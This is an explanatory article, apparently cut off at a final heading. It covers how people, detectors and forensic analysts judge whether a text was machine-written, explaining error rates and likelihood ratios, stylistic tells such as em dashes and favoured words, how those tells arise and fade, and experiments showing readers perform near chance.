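# Identifying machine-written text by human and forensic judgment as models learn to avoid tells

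## What it means to judge who wrote a text

Identifying machine-written text means deciding, from the words alone, whether they were written by a person or by a language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Teachers, editors and sometimes courts have had to decide this since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. They read closely, run software, or ask specialists who measure writing style. The task keeps changing because developers train new models, and users prompt them and edit their output, in ways that remove the habits readers used to recognise.

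In September 2025 a teacher in Maryland sent a 17-year-old student a screenshot from a detector, software that classifies a text as human or machine. It showed a 30.76% probability that she had used AI on an assignment describing the music she listens to. She replied that she had not and asked the teacher to try a different detector. The teacher did not answer and lowered her grade. According to NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025), the teacher met the student's mother in November and said they had never seen the reply. The mother said that by the end of the meeting the teacher no longer believed the accusation.

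Taken literally, the number on the screenshot meant there was a more than two-in-three chance that the student had worked unaided. But percentages from different detectors mean different things. Turnitin's is the share of a text that its software classifies as machine-generated, and the company warns that scores of 20% or lower are less reliable. GPTZero's is the likelihood that a text is machine-generated, and its co-founder Edward Tian told NPR that anything under 50% means the text is more likely human. The phrase "used AI" can also mean different things.

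### Four questions in one accusation

A teacher who writes "you used AI" may mean that a model produced the wording, supplied the ideas, or tidied up a draft, or that the student did not write the assignment. Evidence for one of these claims can provide no support for another.

The clearest distinction in judging who wrote a text is between its wording and its ideas. Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaLens*, define a document's ideas as what its author decided to say (its claims, events and organisation), as opposed to the words that express it. Machine text is text whose wording a language model produced, whoever supplied the ideas. Wording and ideas can each come from a person or a model, which gives four combinations. Rajendhran and colleagues tested all four with Pangram, a commercial detector that classifies wording, and their own program, IdeaLens, which reduces a document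 to an outline and classifies the outline.

| Ideas from | Wording from | Example | Pangram 4 flags as machine | IdeaLens flags as machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | An essay written unaided | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Person | Model | A model writes up a person's detailed plan | 92.4% | 6.8% |
| Model | Person | A person writes up a model's plan | 8.0% | 68.0% |
| Model | Model | A model answers a one-line prompt | 97.3% | 91.1% |

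The figures come from different sets of texts, so it is best to compare the two programs on the same set. The set in which people wrote up a model's plan has only 50 stories, by 17 computer science graduate students and academics, so Pangram's 8% is four stories. Even so, the two programs disagree wherever the ideas and the wording come from different sources, as one would expect if they measure different things.

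A dispute in August 2026 turned on this difference. Pangram flagged a *Wall Street Journal* opinion column by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller, who confirmed to the news site NOTUS that he had used AI in writing it. "I write everything using AI now," he told Stein (2026), in *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller's WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI*, comparing it to using a calculator. The newspaper's opinion editor, Paul Gigot, answered that what mattered was whether the column reflected the author's own argument. Nobody published the chat logs that could have settled that question. IdeaLens estimated a 98.3% probability that the ideas came from a machine, but Rajendhran and colleagues note that this is a prediction, not direct evidence of how the column was produced.

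Text that AI has edited is harder to classify. A student told NPR that GPTZero had flagged an assignment he wrote himself. He had cleaned it up with Grammarly, which uses AI to correct grammar, and his teacher suspected that this had triggered the software. When Rajendhran and colleagues tested human essays to which a model had made minor corrections, Pangram 4 flagged 54.6% of them. It flagged 94.3% after a rewrite that kept the content.

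Whether those flags are mistakes depends on how much machine editing a text can have and still count as human. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, counted any human text that had passed through a model as machine wording, although the lightest edits in one of their collections changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram's developers call a text AI-assisted only above a certain amount of editing, so Desai and colleagues did not score Pangram on model-edited texts. A middling score also doesn't show how much of a text a machine wrote. In an exploratory trial in *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), a researcher's own 980-word passage scored 11% "AI" on Pangram. A version revised and expanded with GPT scored 50%, and nobody could tell from that figure which words were the researcher's and which were GPT's.

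Another question is whether this particular student wrote the text. This belongs to stylometry, which measures writing style to draw conclusions about authorship. More narrowly, it is authorship verification, which Nini, Halvani and colleagues (2026), in *Grammar as a behavioral biometric*, describe as deciding whether the same person wrote two documents. It requires samples of the student's earlier work, which a detector trained to separate human from machine text does not use. A mismatch with those samples would not point to a machine in particular, since text by a parent or a paid ghostwriter would also differ from them. A match is not conclusive either, because of style imitation, in which a model writes in the manner of a particular person, from samples or from training.

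### How a language model writes, and what a tell is

A language model handles text as tokens, which are pieces about the size of a word or smaller. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "the storm closed the coast" it might give "road" 60%, "path" 15%, and spread the rest over thousands of others. Software picks one token, usually partly at random, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The same request can therefore produce a different essay each time, so a teacher who suspects a student used a model has no original to find, as there would be with plagiarism.

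The probabilities come from training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, divides into stages. In pre-training, developers expose a model to an immense amount of material to produce a base model, which continues whatever text it receives by predicting what comes next. In post-training, they turn the base model into an assistant, for instance by training it further on selected examples or by rewarding the answers that people prefer.

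Much of what people recognise as machine style enters during post-training. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had base models and their post-trained versions continue the same human-written openings. The detector Pangram flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' continuations as machine-written, against 9.2% of the base models'.

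A tell is a feature of wording, structure or content that is more common in machine text than in human text. Anand and colleagues list polished phrasing, hedging and very regular structure among the familiar ones. Human writers use all of these too, and plenty of schools teach them. A tell is therefore only a difference in frequency, which can shrink if machine text uses the feature less or human text uses it more. The Maryland student now runs her homework through several detectors and rewrites the sentences they mark, which adds about half an hour to each assignment. People who want to disguise machine text can do the same. Paraphrasing is rewriting a finished text in other words while keeping its meaning. Humanising is any rewriting or prompting meant to make machine text read as human.

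### Why "90% accurate" is not enough

Suppose a judge, human or software, sorts 100 essays, of which a machine wrote ten.

| | Called machine | Called human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine text | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Human text | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

The true positive rate is the share of machine texts that the judge calls machine, here 9 out of 10, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of human texts that the judge calls machine, 9 out of 90, or 10%. The base rate is the share of machine texts in the pile, 10 out of 100, or 10%. Accuracy is the share of all calls that are right, 9 plus 81 out of 100, or 90%.

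If a judge classifies 90% of human essays and 90% of machine essays correctly, then in a class where a machine wrote 10 of the 100 essays, the judge will make 18 accusations, and half of them will be false. In a class where a machine wrote 50 of the 100, the same judge would make 45 correct accusations and 5 false ones, and would still be 90% accurate. Overall accuracy is also not enough to tell which kind of mistakes to expect. In the first class, someone who calls every essay human without reading any scores 90%, and so does someone who catches all ten machine essays but also accuses ten honest students. Desai and colleagues argue that for teachers and prize juries a false accusation is far worse than a miss, which is a reason to ask for the two error rates separately.

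A detector typically computes a score and calls a text machine-written when the score passes a cut-off. Raising the cut-off wrongly flags fewer human writers but misses more machine text, so developers can trade one error for the other. Rajendhran and colleagues set their cut-off using about 80,000 documents that Pangram had labelled human, so that the detector would call 1% of them machine-written.

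Error rates also apply only to the kind of text on which they were measured. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a complaint against Workado, which had advertised its detector as "98 percent" accurate. According to the complaint, independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content, and Workado's model had learned to classify only academic writing. The FTC's final order bars the company from making accuracy claims without competent and reliable evidence.

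A good detector can become similarly unreliable over time. Shortly after OpenAI released GPT 5.4 in March 2026, tests in *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) found that Pangram 3.2 classified 66% of the new model's scientific abstracts as fully human-written, while making no mistakes on the human abstracts. A version of Pangram released in May did much better. Until then, checking only the false positive rate would not have revealed the problem, because only the true positive rate had collapsed.

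Calibration is another property of a judge, the match between how sure the judge is and how often the judge is right. Of the essays that a well-calibrated judge gives a 30% chance of being machine text, about 30% are. A teacher who felt 90% sure of each of the 18 accusations in the table would be badly overconfident. Confidence can be useful without being calibrated. Desai and colleagues asked the model Claude Fable 5.2 to name the writers of human texts, and it was right 87% of the time when it reported a confidence of 25% or more. High confidence went with correct answers, but the result pools all answers at 25% or above, so it cannot show whether answers given with 25% confidence are right a quarter of the time.

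### Weighing a single piece of evidence

Accuracy describes a judge's record over many texts. A teacher with one essay on the desk needs to know how far a particular observation should shift their opinion about that essay, and the likelihood ratio measures this. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if machine text) ÷ P(evidence, if human text)

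It works on odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds stand for the opinion before the evidence, and the posterior odds for the opinion after it.

In the class of 100, the prior odds that an essay is machine text are 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. The judge calls 90% of machine essays machine and 10% of human ones, so an accusation has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. Multiplying the two gives odds of 1 to 1, the same even chance that the table shows. Where half the essays are machine text the prior odds are already 1 to 1, and the same accusation raises them to 9 to 1. The accusation is equally strong evidence in both classes, and only the starting point differs. (These rates are invented for convenience; measured ones can be far better or far worse.)

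Tells work the same way. If a turn of phrase appears in 20% of machine essays and 5% of human ones, finding it gives a likelihood ratio of 4. If the odds that an essay is machine-written were 1 to 9 beforehand, they become 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%, so the essay is still more likely to be human. A second tell of the same strength justifies multiplying by 4 again only if the two occur independently among machine texts and among human texts. They often will not, because a student who has learned to write tidy formal paragraphs will probably show several tells at once. A long list of tells can therefore look like much more evidence than it is.

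The ratio also depends on the rival hypothesis. The 5% in this example has to come from people who write as the suspect might, on similar tasks. If it came from newspaper journalists instead of 17-year-olds, it might be completely different for the same essay.

### Reader, detector, analyst

Three kinds of judge decide who wrote a text, and they have different obligations to their audiences. One kind, the reader, forms an impression. An ordinary reader is a test participant whom researchers did not select for frequent use of language models, and an experienced reader is one who often writes with them or studies their output. Outside a test, a reader may also have evidence beyond the text. One Ohio teacher who spoke to NPR runs every essay through GPTZero. If the score is above 50%, the teacher checks the revision history for time spent and edits made, then talks to the student.

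A detector applies the same procedure to every text, so researchers can measure its error rates on thousands of documents, but it usually cannot give reasons for its results. Johnston (2026), in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, describes writers who say that detectors accused them falsely and who have to guess why. General-purpose language models can now classify texts too, and can also produce an explanation. In May 2026 the literary magazine *Granta* was widely mocked for asking Claude whether AI had written a prize-winning story, whose author was later cleared of misconduct. Desai and colleagues conclude that asking a model would have been reasonable a few months later, since the newest models match specialised detectors.

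A forensic analyst has to explain a conclusion to a court and defend the method behind it. As Nini and colleagues describe the standard, a forensic method returns a likelihood ratio for two stated propositions rather than a yes or no. Their own method divides the probability of the disputed document under a model of the suspect's grammar by its probability under the grammar of a reference population, so an opposing expert can object to the choice of population. The prior odds are for the court to assess, since it also hears about the drafts, the deadlines and who else had access to the computer.

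## The traces that language models leave in text, and how they change

A judge can identify machine text only if it differs from human text in a way the judge can notice or measure. Much of machine style enters during post-training, so developers can also remove it later.

### What post-training adds

The most direct evidence for the role of post-training is a comparison by Anand and colleagues, in which the detector Pangram flagged almost all of the post-trained models' text but little of the base models'. GPTZero similarly flagged 84.5% of the post-trained models' continuations and 2.9% of the base models'. The models continued 500 openings of about 75 to 100 tokens from human texts, 100 each from college essays, news articles, scientific abstracts, short stories and opinion pieces. The researchers kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human one. Pre-training, opening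 and approximate length were therefore the same, so post-training was the main difference.

Detector companies may have trained their software mainly on the output of assistants, in which case a low score for base models would partly reflect what the detectors had seen. Anand and colleagues therefore also used a measure that needs no detector. For each word in a text, they found the longest run of words starting there that also appears, word for word, in a large collection of public text from before 2023. They then averaged the lengths of these runs:

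overlap = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_N) ÷ N

Here N is the number of words and ℓᵢ is the length of the run that starts at word i. If a four-word text appears whole in the collection, the runs are 4, 3, 2 and 1 words long and the overlap is 2.5. In all five kinds of text, human continuations overlapped most with the collection, followed by those from base models and then those from post-trained models. The collection includes some of the sources the human texts came from, which raises their overlap, so the gap between base and post-trained models is more informative.

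One weakness of the design is that the base models received only the bare opening, while the post-trained models received an instruction to write, say, a news article beginning with given words. When the researchers gave three pairs of models the same bare opening, the detection rate was still 31 to 90 percentage points higher after post-training. Prompting therefore explains part of the gap, but in at least one pair it doesn't explain most of it. The researchers also removed a single direction from the internal activity of 11 post-trained models. Pangram's detection rate fell by more than 70 points in seven of them, but by less than 10 in three others. In many models, much of what the detector responds to seems to be one component that post-training adds.

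Anand and colleagues could not tell which part of post-training was responsible. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is a rare account of how one habit arose. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in metaphors. OpenAI had been training a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, and in 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward for that personality gave higher scores to answers containing these words. The personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI attributes this to developers reusing model-written answers as training material, which can spread a rewarded habit to settings where nobody rewarded it. The company withdrew the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5, which had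 started training before OpenAI found the cause, also had the habit.

Training on raters' preferences may also explain why some language models use the phrase "rather than" so often. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) studied the phrase in papers on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. They found that raters tend to choose answers that contain it, as do open reward models, which are programs that predict what raters will like. They conjecture that saying what a claim does not mean looks careful in a single answer, and that raters, who compare single answers, never experience how tiresome it becomes over a whole paper. But Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a version from each stage of post-training, used the phrase no more often after training on raters' preferences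 than before, which counts against this explanation. Heavy use appeared only in commercial models, whose preference data outsiders cannot inspect.

### Generated text and edited text

If post-training produces a recognisable style, some of it might hold across models and subjects. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, compared about 5,000 human texts with about 40,000 texts by eight open models. The texts were Wikipedia articles, how-to guides, scientific abstracts, Reddit answers and short stories. Of 14 simple measures of style, two separated machine from human text most consistently.

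One is lexical diversity, the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words. The other is entropy, which is high when a text spreads its vocabulary evenly and low when a few words account for much of it:

entropy = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w)

Here p(w) is the share of the text's words that are the word w, and the sum runs over all the different words. "The cat saw the dog" has four different words out of five, so its lexical diversity is 0.8. "The" has a share of 0.4 and the other three words 0.2 each, so the entropy is about 1.92 bits. If all five words were different, the diversity would be 1 and the entropy about 2.32 bits.

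On average, machine texts were one standard deviation above human texts in entropy and two above in lexical diversity. A simple statistical classifier using all 14 measures sorted 91.7% of texts correctly when half were machine text. Lexical diversity was among the five most useful measures in all but one of 14 tests, the one on texts by GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. The classifier was only 79.5% accurate on that model's texts, and it did about as well on two newer commercial models, Gemini-3-Flash (82.1%) and GPT-5.4-mini (78.6%). These differences between machine and human text are consistent across subjects but smaller in some of the models that people are more likely to use.

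Earlier research on lexical diversity had found the opposite. Rudnicka and Juzek (2026), in *Beyond "AI Language"*, cite a survey of 44 studies, most of them about GPT models, which found that machine text was less diverse than human text. Diversity falls as a text gets longer, because words repeat more. Shan and colleagues report that both of their measures remained important when they controlled for length, so the disagreement may also come from the models. A teacher therefore could not safely treat a rich or a poor vocabulary as a sign of machine text in general.

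Shan and colleagues then had three models edit 1,000 human texts, following 31 instructions that ranged from correcting grammar to adding detail. Editing raised lexical diversity only slightly and lowered entropy, whereas generated text is high in both. It mainly reduced the share of content words (those other than grammatical words such as "the" and "of"). The classifier correctly ranked an edited text against a fully generated one 98% of the time, and against an untouched human text 80% of the time. EditLens, a detector designed to recognise machine editing, reached 97% on that second task, so editing leaves traces, but mostly outside these 14 measures. This may be why Pangram could flag more than half of the lightly edited essays described earlier, even though they remain close in style to the human originals.

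### The main families of tells

Readers usually notice particular features of a text rather than calculating its entropy, and words are the easiest features to count. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which GPT-4-era models used "tapestry", "palpable" and "camaraderie" more than 100 times as often as human writers. Models also overuse certain words in other languages. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) lists overused words for each language it covers, including "align" and "crucial" in English.

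Language models also leave traces in their sentence patterns. Machine text of the same period had more nouns made from verbs ("the implementation of" where a person might write "implementing") and more clauses like the second half of "the river flooded, leaving hundreds homeless". The phrase "rather than" is a newer example. Zamaraeva and colleagues counted 0.13 uses per 1,000 words in NLP papers from 2019 and 0.99 in papers from 2026. Two of the researchers judged individual uses without knowing the year. They found almost none of the 2019 uses annoying and about one in ten of the 2026 uses, but they seldom agreed on which ones.

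The best-known punctuation tell is the em dash, the long dash that sets off part of a sentence. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) points out that most keyboards have no key for it, so a person often has to insert it deliberately, while a model generates it like any other token. But word processors can insert it automatically, and some people like using it.

Language models sometimes invent quotations, which a reader can check. *AI-generated podcasts* (2025) reports on 20 podcasts that NotebookLM, Google's tool for turning documents into spoken discussions, generated from an empty file. In one, the model made up a quotation, apparently because its instructions asked for a memorable detail or quote. A false quotation in an essay is good evidence that something went wrong, but it doesn't prove that a model wrote the essay, because people also invent quotations or copy invented ones.

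Vague endings and a lack of concrete detail are harder to count. A typical vague ending promises a benefit without saying what it is. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) found that GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, overproduced one such phrase, "is expected to contribute". The phrase "existing methods often" lets a writer criticise earlier research without naming any of it. *SciZoom* (2026) found that this phrase became 10.3 times as frequent in machine-learning abstracts after language models arrived, while growth in the number of papers would have produced a rise of only 1.68 times. However, people also wrote vague conclusions long before 2022, including students who had not done the reading.

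### How tells rise and fall

Research on excess vocabulary measures these changes across whole fields. It projects how often each word would have appeared if trends from before ChatGPT had continued, and compares the projection with the actual count. If a word should appear in 1% of abstracts but appears in 3%, and language models account for the whole excess, then authors used them on at least 2% of the abstracts. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that researchers applied this kind of reasoning to more than 15 million biomedical abstracts and concluded that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5% of those published in 2024.

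*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied a related method to the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. Of 14,484 common words, 796 surged after 2022, including "establish" and "underscore", and 199 declined, including "good" and "happen". Another 71 rose and then dropped. "Delve" was almost absent before 2023, peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025. The changes were largest in computer science and smallest in mathematics, so the same word can be much stronger evidence in one field than in another.

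Other tells have lasted longer. Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, found that "across", a word so ordinary that few readers would suspect it, had continued to become more common in abstracts of scientific preprints up to April 2026. Hedging, which Anand and colleagues list among the familiar marks of machine style, has become rarer in some academic writing. Words such as "may" and "possibly" fell 13% below projection in engineering abstracts and 22.8% below it in machine-learning abstracts, according to *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026). A reader who learned from chatbots that hedging is suspicious might therefore misjudge a cautious abstract.

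*Generative AI and the future of scientometrics* (2025) suggests that "delve" declined because writers learned to delete it once it became notorious, or because newer models used it less. Both probably happened. *Beyond Via* (2026) found that newer models had abandoned "delve" and "intricate". In the Korean study, the marker words that GPT-4o mini produced most fell back towards their old trend in 2026, while those that 2026 models produced kept rising. If writers had only been deleting notorious words, there would be no particular reason for the two groups to match the two generations of models.

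The change goes beyond a few words. Rudnicka and Juzek compared texts that six models had produced for a 2024 dataset with texts that six mostly newer models wrote from the same prompts. On the main dimension along which the frequencies of common words varied, all six models from the earlier set fell on one side and five of the six from the later set fell on the other. The exception was Mistral Nemo, released in mid-2024. The older style was formal and full of nouns such as "individuals" and "information". The newer one was more direct and argumentative, with more uses of "because", "but" and "not". The texts differed more between generations than between companies, although individual models also had their own profiles. The analysis covered only texts about health misinformation, where newer models may have become more willing to contradict false claims.

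Developers have deliberately changed some tells. In November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would avoid em dashes if users told it to in their custom instructions, which apply to every conversation. It had previously ignored such requests, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen if you tell it not to*. OpenAI did not remove the dash from ChatGPT's default style, as heise online's *Sam Altman: ChatGPT uses fewer em dashes* noted. A few months later, Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, measured how much models differed in their use of the dash. Twelve models wrote essays of about 1,000 words on everyday topics, first freely and then with an instruction to write plain prose without headings, lists or other formatting. The table shows seven of them.

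| Writer | Em dashes per 1,000 words | With the plain-prose instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| GPT-4o | 4.12 | 2.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.53 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Eight published human essays | 3.23 on average (from 0.33 to 17.12) | not tested |

Among OpenAI's models, the rate of em dashes fell by more than 80% between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. One human essay had more em dashes than any of the models, and another had fewer than most of them. With so few human essays, their average is only a rough guide, but their range shows that frequent em dashes in a single essay are weak evidence of machine writing. The absence of em dashes is even weaker evidence of human writing, since some models produce none and others will leave them out if asked.

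As one tell fades, another can become more common. In the study by Zamaraeva and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote papers from the titles and abstracts of real 2019 papers and used "rather than" about as rarely as the original authors. Given the same material, GPT-6-sol used it 18 times as often as the original authors. When GPT-6-sol revised papers it had written from 2026 abstracts, it used the phrase less often, but constructions like "X, not Y" increased from 1.42 to 1.94 per 1,000 words. A reader looking only for "rather than" would have seen an improvement.

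### When people sound like the machine

People also pick up the vocabulary of the models they use, or of other people who use them. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* describes an analysis of about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks, in which "delve", "meticulous" and "intricacies" became abruptly more common after ChatGPT's release. The researchers estimated how often the words would have been used without ChatGPT and attributed the difference to it. Some speakers may have been reading scripts that a model helped write, which would not be a change in their own vocabulary.

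*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) avoids much of this problem by examining unscripted speech. Some of the words that models overuse had become more common in speech too, but less sharply than in writing. The paper calls a link with AI plausible and does not rule out that models amplified trends already under way. For someone judging a text, the cause matters less than the fact that people who write without AI now use more of the words that readers associate with machines.

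The likelihood ratio measures how much this weakens a tell. The phrase in the earlier example appeared in 20% of machine essays and 5% of human ones, a ratio of 4. If people pick up the phrase and it appears in 10% of human essays, the ratio falls to 2. A teacher who still assumes a ratio of 4 will be too suspicious of everyone who uses the phrase. A tell can even reverse. If new models avoid "delve" while some people continue to use it, the word in a recent essay becomes slight evidence of a human writer, though the student may have used an old model.

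In the papers that Zamaraeva and colleagues collected, GPT-6-sol used "rather than" at least once in all 200 papers it wrote from 2019 abstracts, while 60 of the 200 original papers contained it. Had the model existed in 2019, finding the phrase in a paper from that year would have given a likelihood ratio of about 3.3 in favour of GPT-6-sol. For 2026 abstracts, the phrase appeared in all 200 of the model's papers and 187 of the originals, a ratio of 1.07, which is almost no evidence. Counting how often the phrase appears helps more, but the model's rate was 18 times that of the originals for 2019 and only about twice theirs for 2026. Models probably helped to write some of the 2026 originals, and nobody knows which ones, so the rate among people who wrote unaided could be lower. Estimating that rate today requires recent writing that is certain to be human, which is much harder to find than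 it was in 2019.

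## Experiments with ordinary readers

The differences between machine and human text described so far show up when a program counts words across thousands of documents. A reader usually has only one document and must notice something odd in it. In most experiments, ordinary readers did little better than chance.

### Thirty recent studies

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviews studies in which people tried to tell machine-made text, images or voices from human ones. A search of Scopus, a database of academic publications, returned 22,541 records from 2025 and 2026. Ramos screened titles and abstracts in order of relevance and stopped after 1,200, because the last 100 had contained nothing suitable. This left 44 studies that looked suitable, and 30 remained after a full reading.

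Accuracy ranged from 28%, for 20 university instructors trying to spot machine translations, to 100%, for two expert poets who both picked out a machine's poem. The 30 studies gave 34 estimates, 24 of them for text. Ramos calculated a 95% confidence interval for each estimate to allow for chance variation in small samples. Only 2 of the 24 text intervals lay wholly above 50%, the score expected from guessing. In one of these studies, 576 Hungarian readers correctly identified who or what had written a story 66% of the time. In the other, a small study of conversations with an avatar, participants told beforehand that their partner might be a chatbot were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who were not told.

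The count of 2 out of 24 probably makes readers look worse than they are. Most of the studies published only averages, so Ramos used the number of readers as the sample size, however many texts each had judged. By this method, two readers who get every text right have an interval from about 34% to 100%, which does not count as better than guessing. A study whose readers average 59% would need about 119 of them for the whole interval to be above 50%, and 16 of the 21 text studies had 80 readers or fewer. Most of the text studies were therefore too small to show a modest ability by this method.

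Small samples are common in this research. In *Distinguishing Between AI-Generated and Human-Written Electronic Residency Application Service (ERAS) Personal Statements*, eight reviewers rated the quality of ten personal statements for medical training posts, and their ratings of the human and machine statements did not differ significantly. The researchers estimated that their study had only a 14.1% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference.

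Ramos did not pool all 30 studies because their designs differed too much. Across seven studies of application statements, essays and academic manuscripts, the average weighted by sample size was 58%. The review relied on one database, which may miss recent computer science papers.

### Three larger experiments

A large test gives a similar figure. Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, had 214 people judge 500 texts in ten genres, half written by people and half by language models. About 59% of the 7,943 judgments that passed quality checks were correct. If readers were equally accurate on both kinds of text, a verdict of "machine" would have a likelihood ratio of 0.59 ÷ 0.41, or about 1.4. For an essay with a 10% chance of being machine-written, that verdict would raise the chance to about 14%. The participants leaned slightly towards answering "human", which makes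 their "machine" verdicts a little more informative than this. Two detectors reached 88% on the same texts, so the texts contained usable differences.

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about news in *Can Humans Tell?*. On their website JudgeGPT, 1,054 people gave 2,318 ratings of news items on a slider from "certainly machine" to "certainly human". The average ratings of human and machine items did not differ significantly (p = .38, so a gap at least this large would arise 38% of the time if readers saw no difference). The machine items came from six models, and readers could not reliably recognise text from any of them, including small models that can run on a home computer.

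But about 98% of the items were machine text. If participants saw items in that proportion, only about 46 of the ratings were of human items, too few to detect a difference unless it was fairly large. The published figures are also inconsistent, because the paper's minimum of five items per participant would have produced at least 5,270 ratings.

*Interrupting the Chain* (2026), a study of disinformation by the same researchers, used the same website. In it, 504 people made 2,438 judgments of true and false news items, most of them written by seven language models. They recognised the origin of false machine-written items 58.6% of the time, but of true ones only 44.6%. One possible reason is that some readers took a false claim as a sign of a machine, which would make accurate machine text harder to spot. People who answered within 34 seconds were right about the origin 47.8% of the time,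 compared with 56.4% for slower answers. Taking time may help, or careful people may be both slower and better at the task.

The two papers describe the slider as running in opposite directions. If the second paper has the direction backwards, its 44.6% should be 55.4%, and truthful machine text would be the easier kind to recognise. Both studies used the same website, so they may share participants and their results may not be independent.

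### Shared rules that mislead

Older experiments offer an explanation for these poor scores. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) reports six experiments in which 4,600 participants read self-descriptions for job, dating and holiday-rental sites, some of them written by models of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 generation. In the three main experiments, participants correctly judged whether a person or a model had written the text 50 to 52% of the time. Paying them for correct answers made almost no difference.

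Participants agreed with each other slightly more often than chance predicts, so they must have been following some of the same rules. The researchers compared the features that made participants suspect a machine with the features that actually distinguished machine text. Participants were right to suspect nonsensical and repetitive descriptions, which were more likely to come from a machine. But they were also 5% more likely to call a description machine-written if it had grammatical problems, although such descriptions were 15% less likely to be machine-written. They also suspected long words and unusual word pairs, which were more common in human text. They took mentions of family and the word "I" as signs of a human writer, but these were equally common in human and machine text.

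A separate group of 1,300 people marked whether descriptions were nonsensical, ungrammatical or repetitive, without judging who wrote them. The researchers classified a description as machine text if at least a third of its raters marked it as nonsensical or repetitive. This method was right 58.8% of the time, against 51.7% for people who judged authorship directly. Readers evidently noticed some useful signs, but they also followed misleading ones, which cancelled out the benefit. Readers' shared rules for judging authorship also made them easy to fool. When the researchers selected machine descriptions that looked human by these rules, participants judged 65.7% of them human, compared with 51.7% of the descriptions that people had written.

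In a Japanese survey reported in *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle* (Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), 403 adults read eight short comments on public policy, one written by a person and seven by different language models. Participants judged the human comment machine-written slightly more often (47.9%) than the machine comments (44.1% on average), though with only one human comment, this could be a peculiarity of that text. OpenAI's o1 model passed for a person most often, with 59.3% of participants judging its comment human. Participants mostly explained their answers by impressions of phrasing and expression, while software that counted grammatical patterns correctly classified 99.8% of a larger collection of texts.

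### Teachers, clinicians and admissions staff

In most experiments, people who read for a living have not done better than other readers. The table shows five studies from Ramos's review.

| Judges | Texts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 60 trainee teachers | Essays in the style of 17-year-olds | 49.9% correct |
| 63 university lecturers | Excerpts resembling German theses | 57% of machine and 64% of human texts correct |
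| 20 oral and facial surgeons | Manuscripts of about 2,500 words | 54% correct |
| 17 medical school admissions readers | Personal statements | 56% correct |
| 2 raters of physical therapy applicants | Personal statements | 97% and 99% correct |

The two physical therapy raters are an exception. They also agreed with each other almost perfectly, which suggests that the machine statements in that set had something obvious in common. Two raters are too few to show whether their colleagues would have noticed it.

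Professional experience can even mislead readers. *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which new teachers could not distinguish machine essays from those of students learning English. Experienced teachers did slightly better with good essays but failed with weak ones, possibly because they did not expect a model to write badly, although models will do so on request.

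Readers also mix up quality and authorship. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed psychologists and psychotherapists compared psychological advice from a model with advice from experts. They could not tell which was which (p = .27), and they rated the model's advice higher for some kinds of empathy. Even so, 93.55% preferred whichever advice they believed an expert had written. The belief may have raised their opinion of the advice, or they may have assumed that the better advice was the expert's. In *Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays*, the admissions readers in the table scored machine essays marginally higher than human ones. A reader who expects machine text to be worse would tend to suspect the wrong applicants.

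### Genre and length

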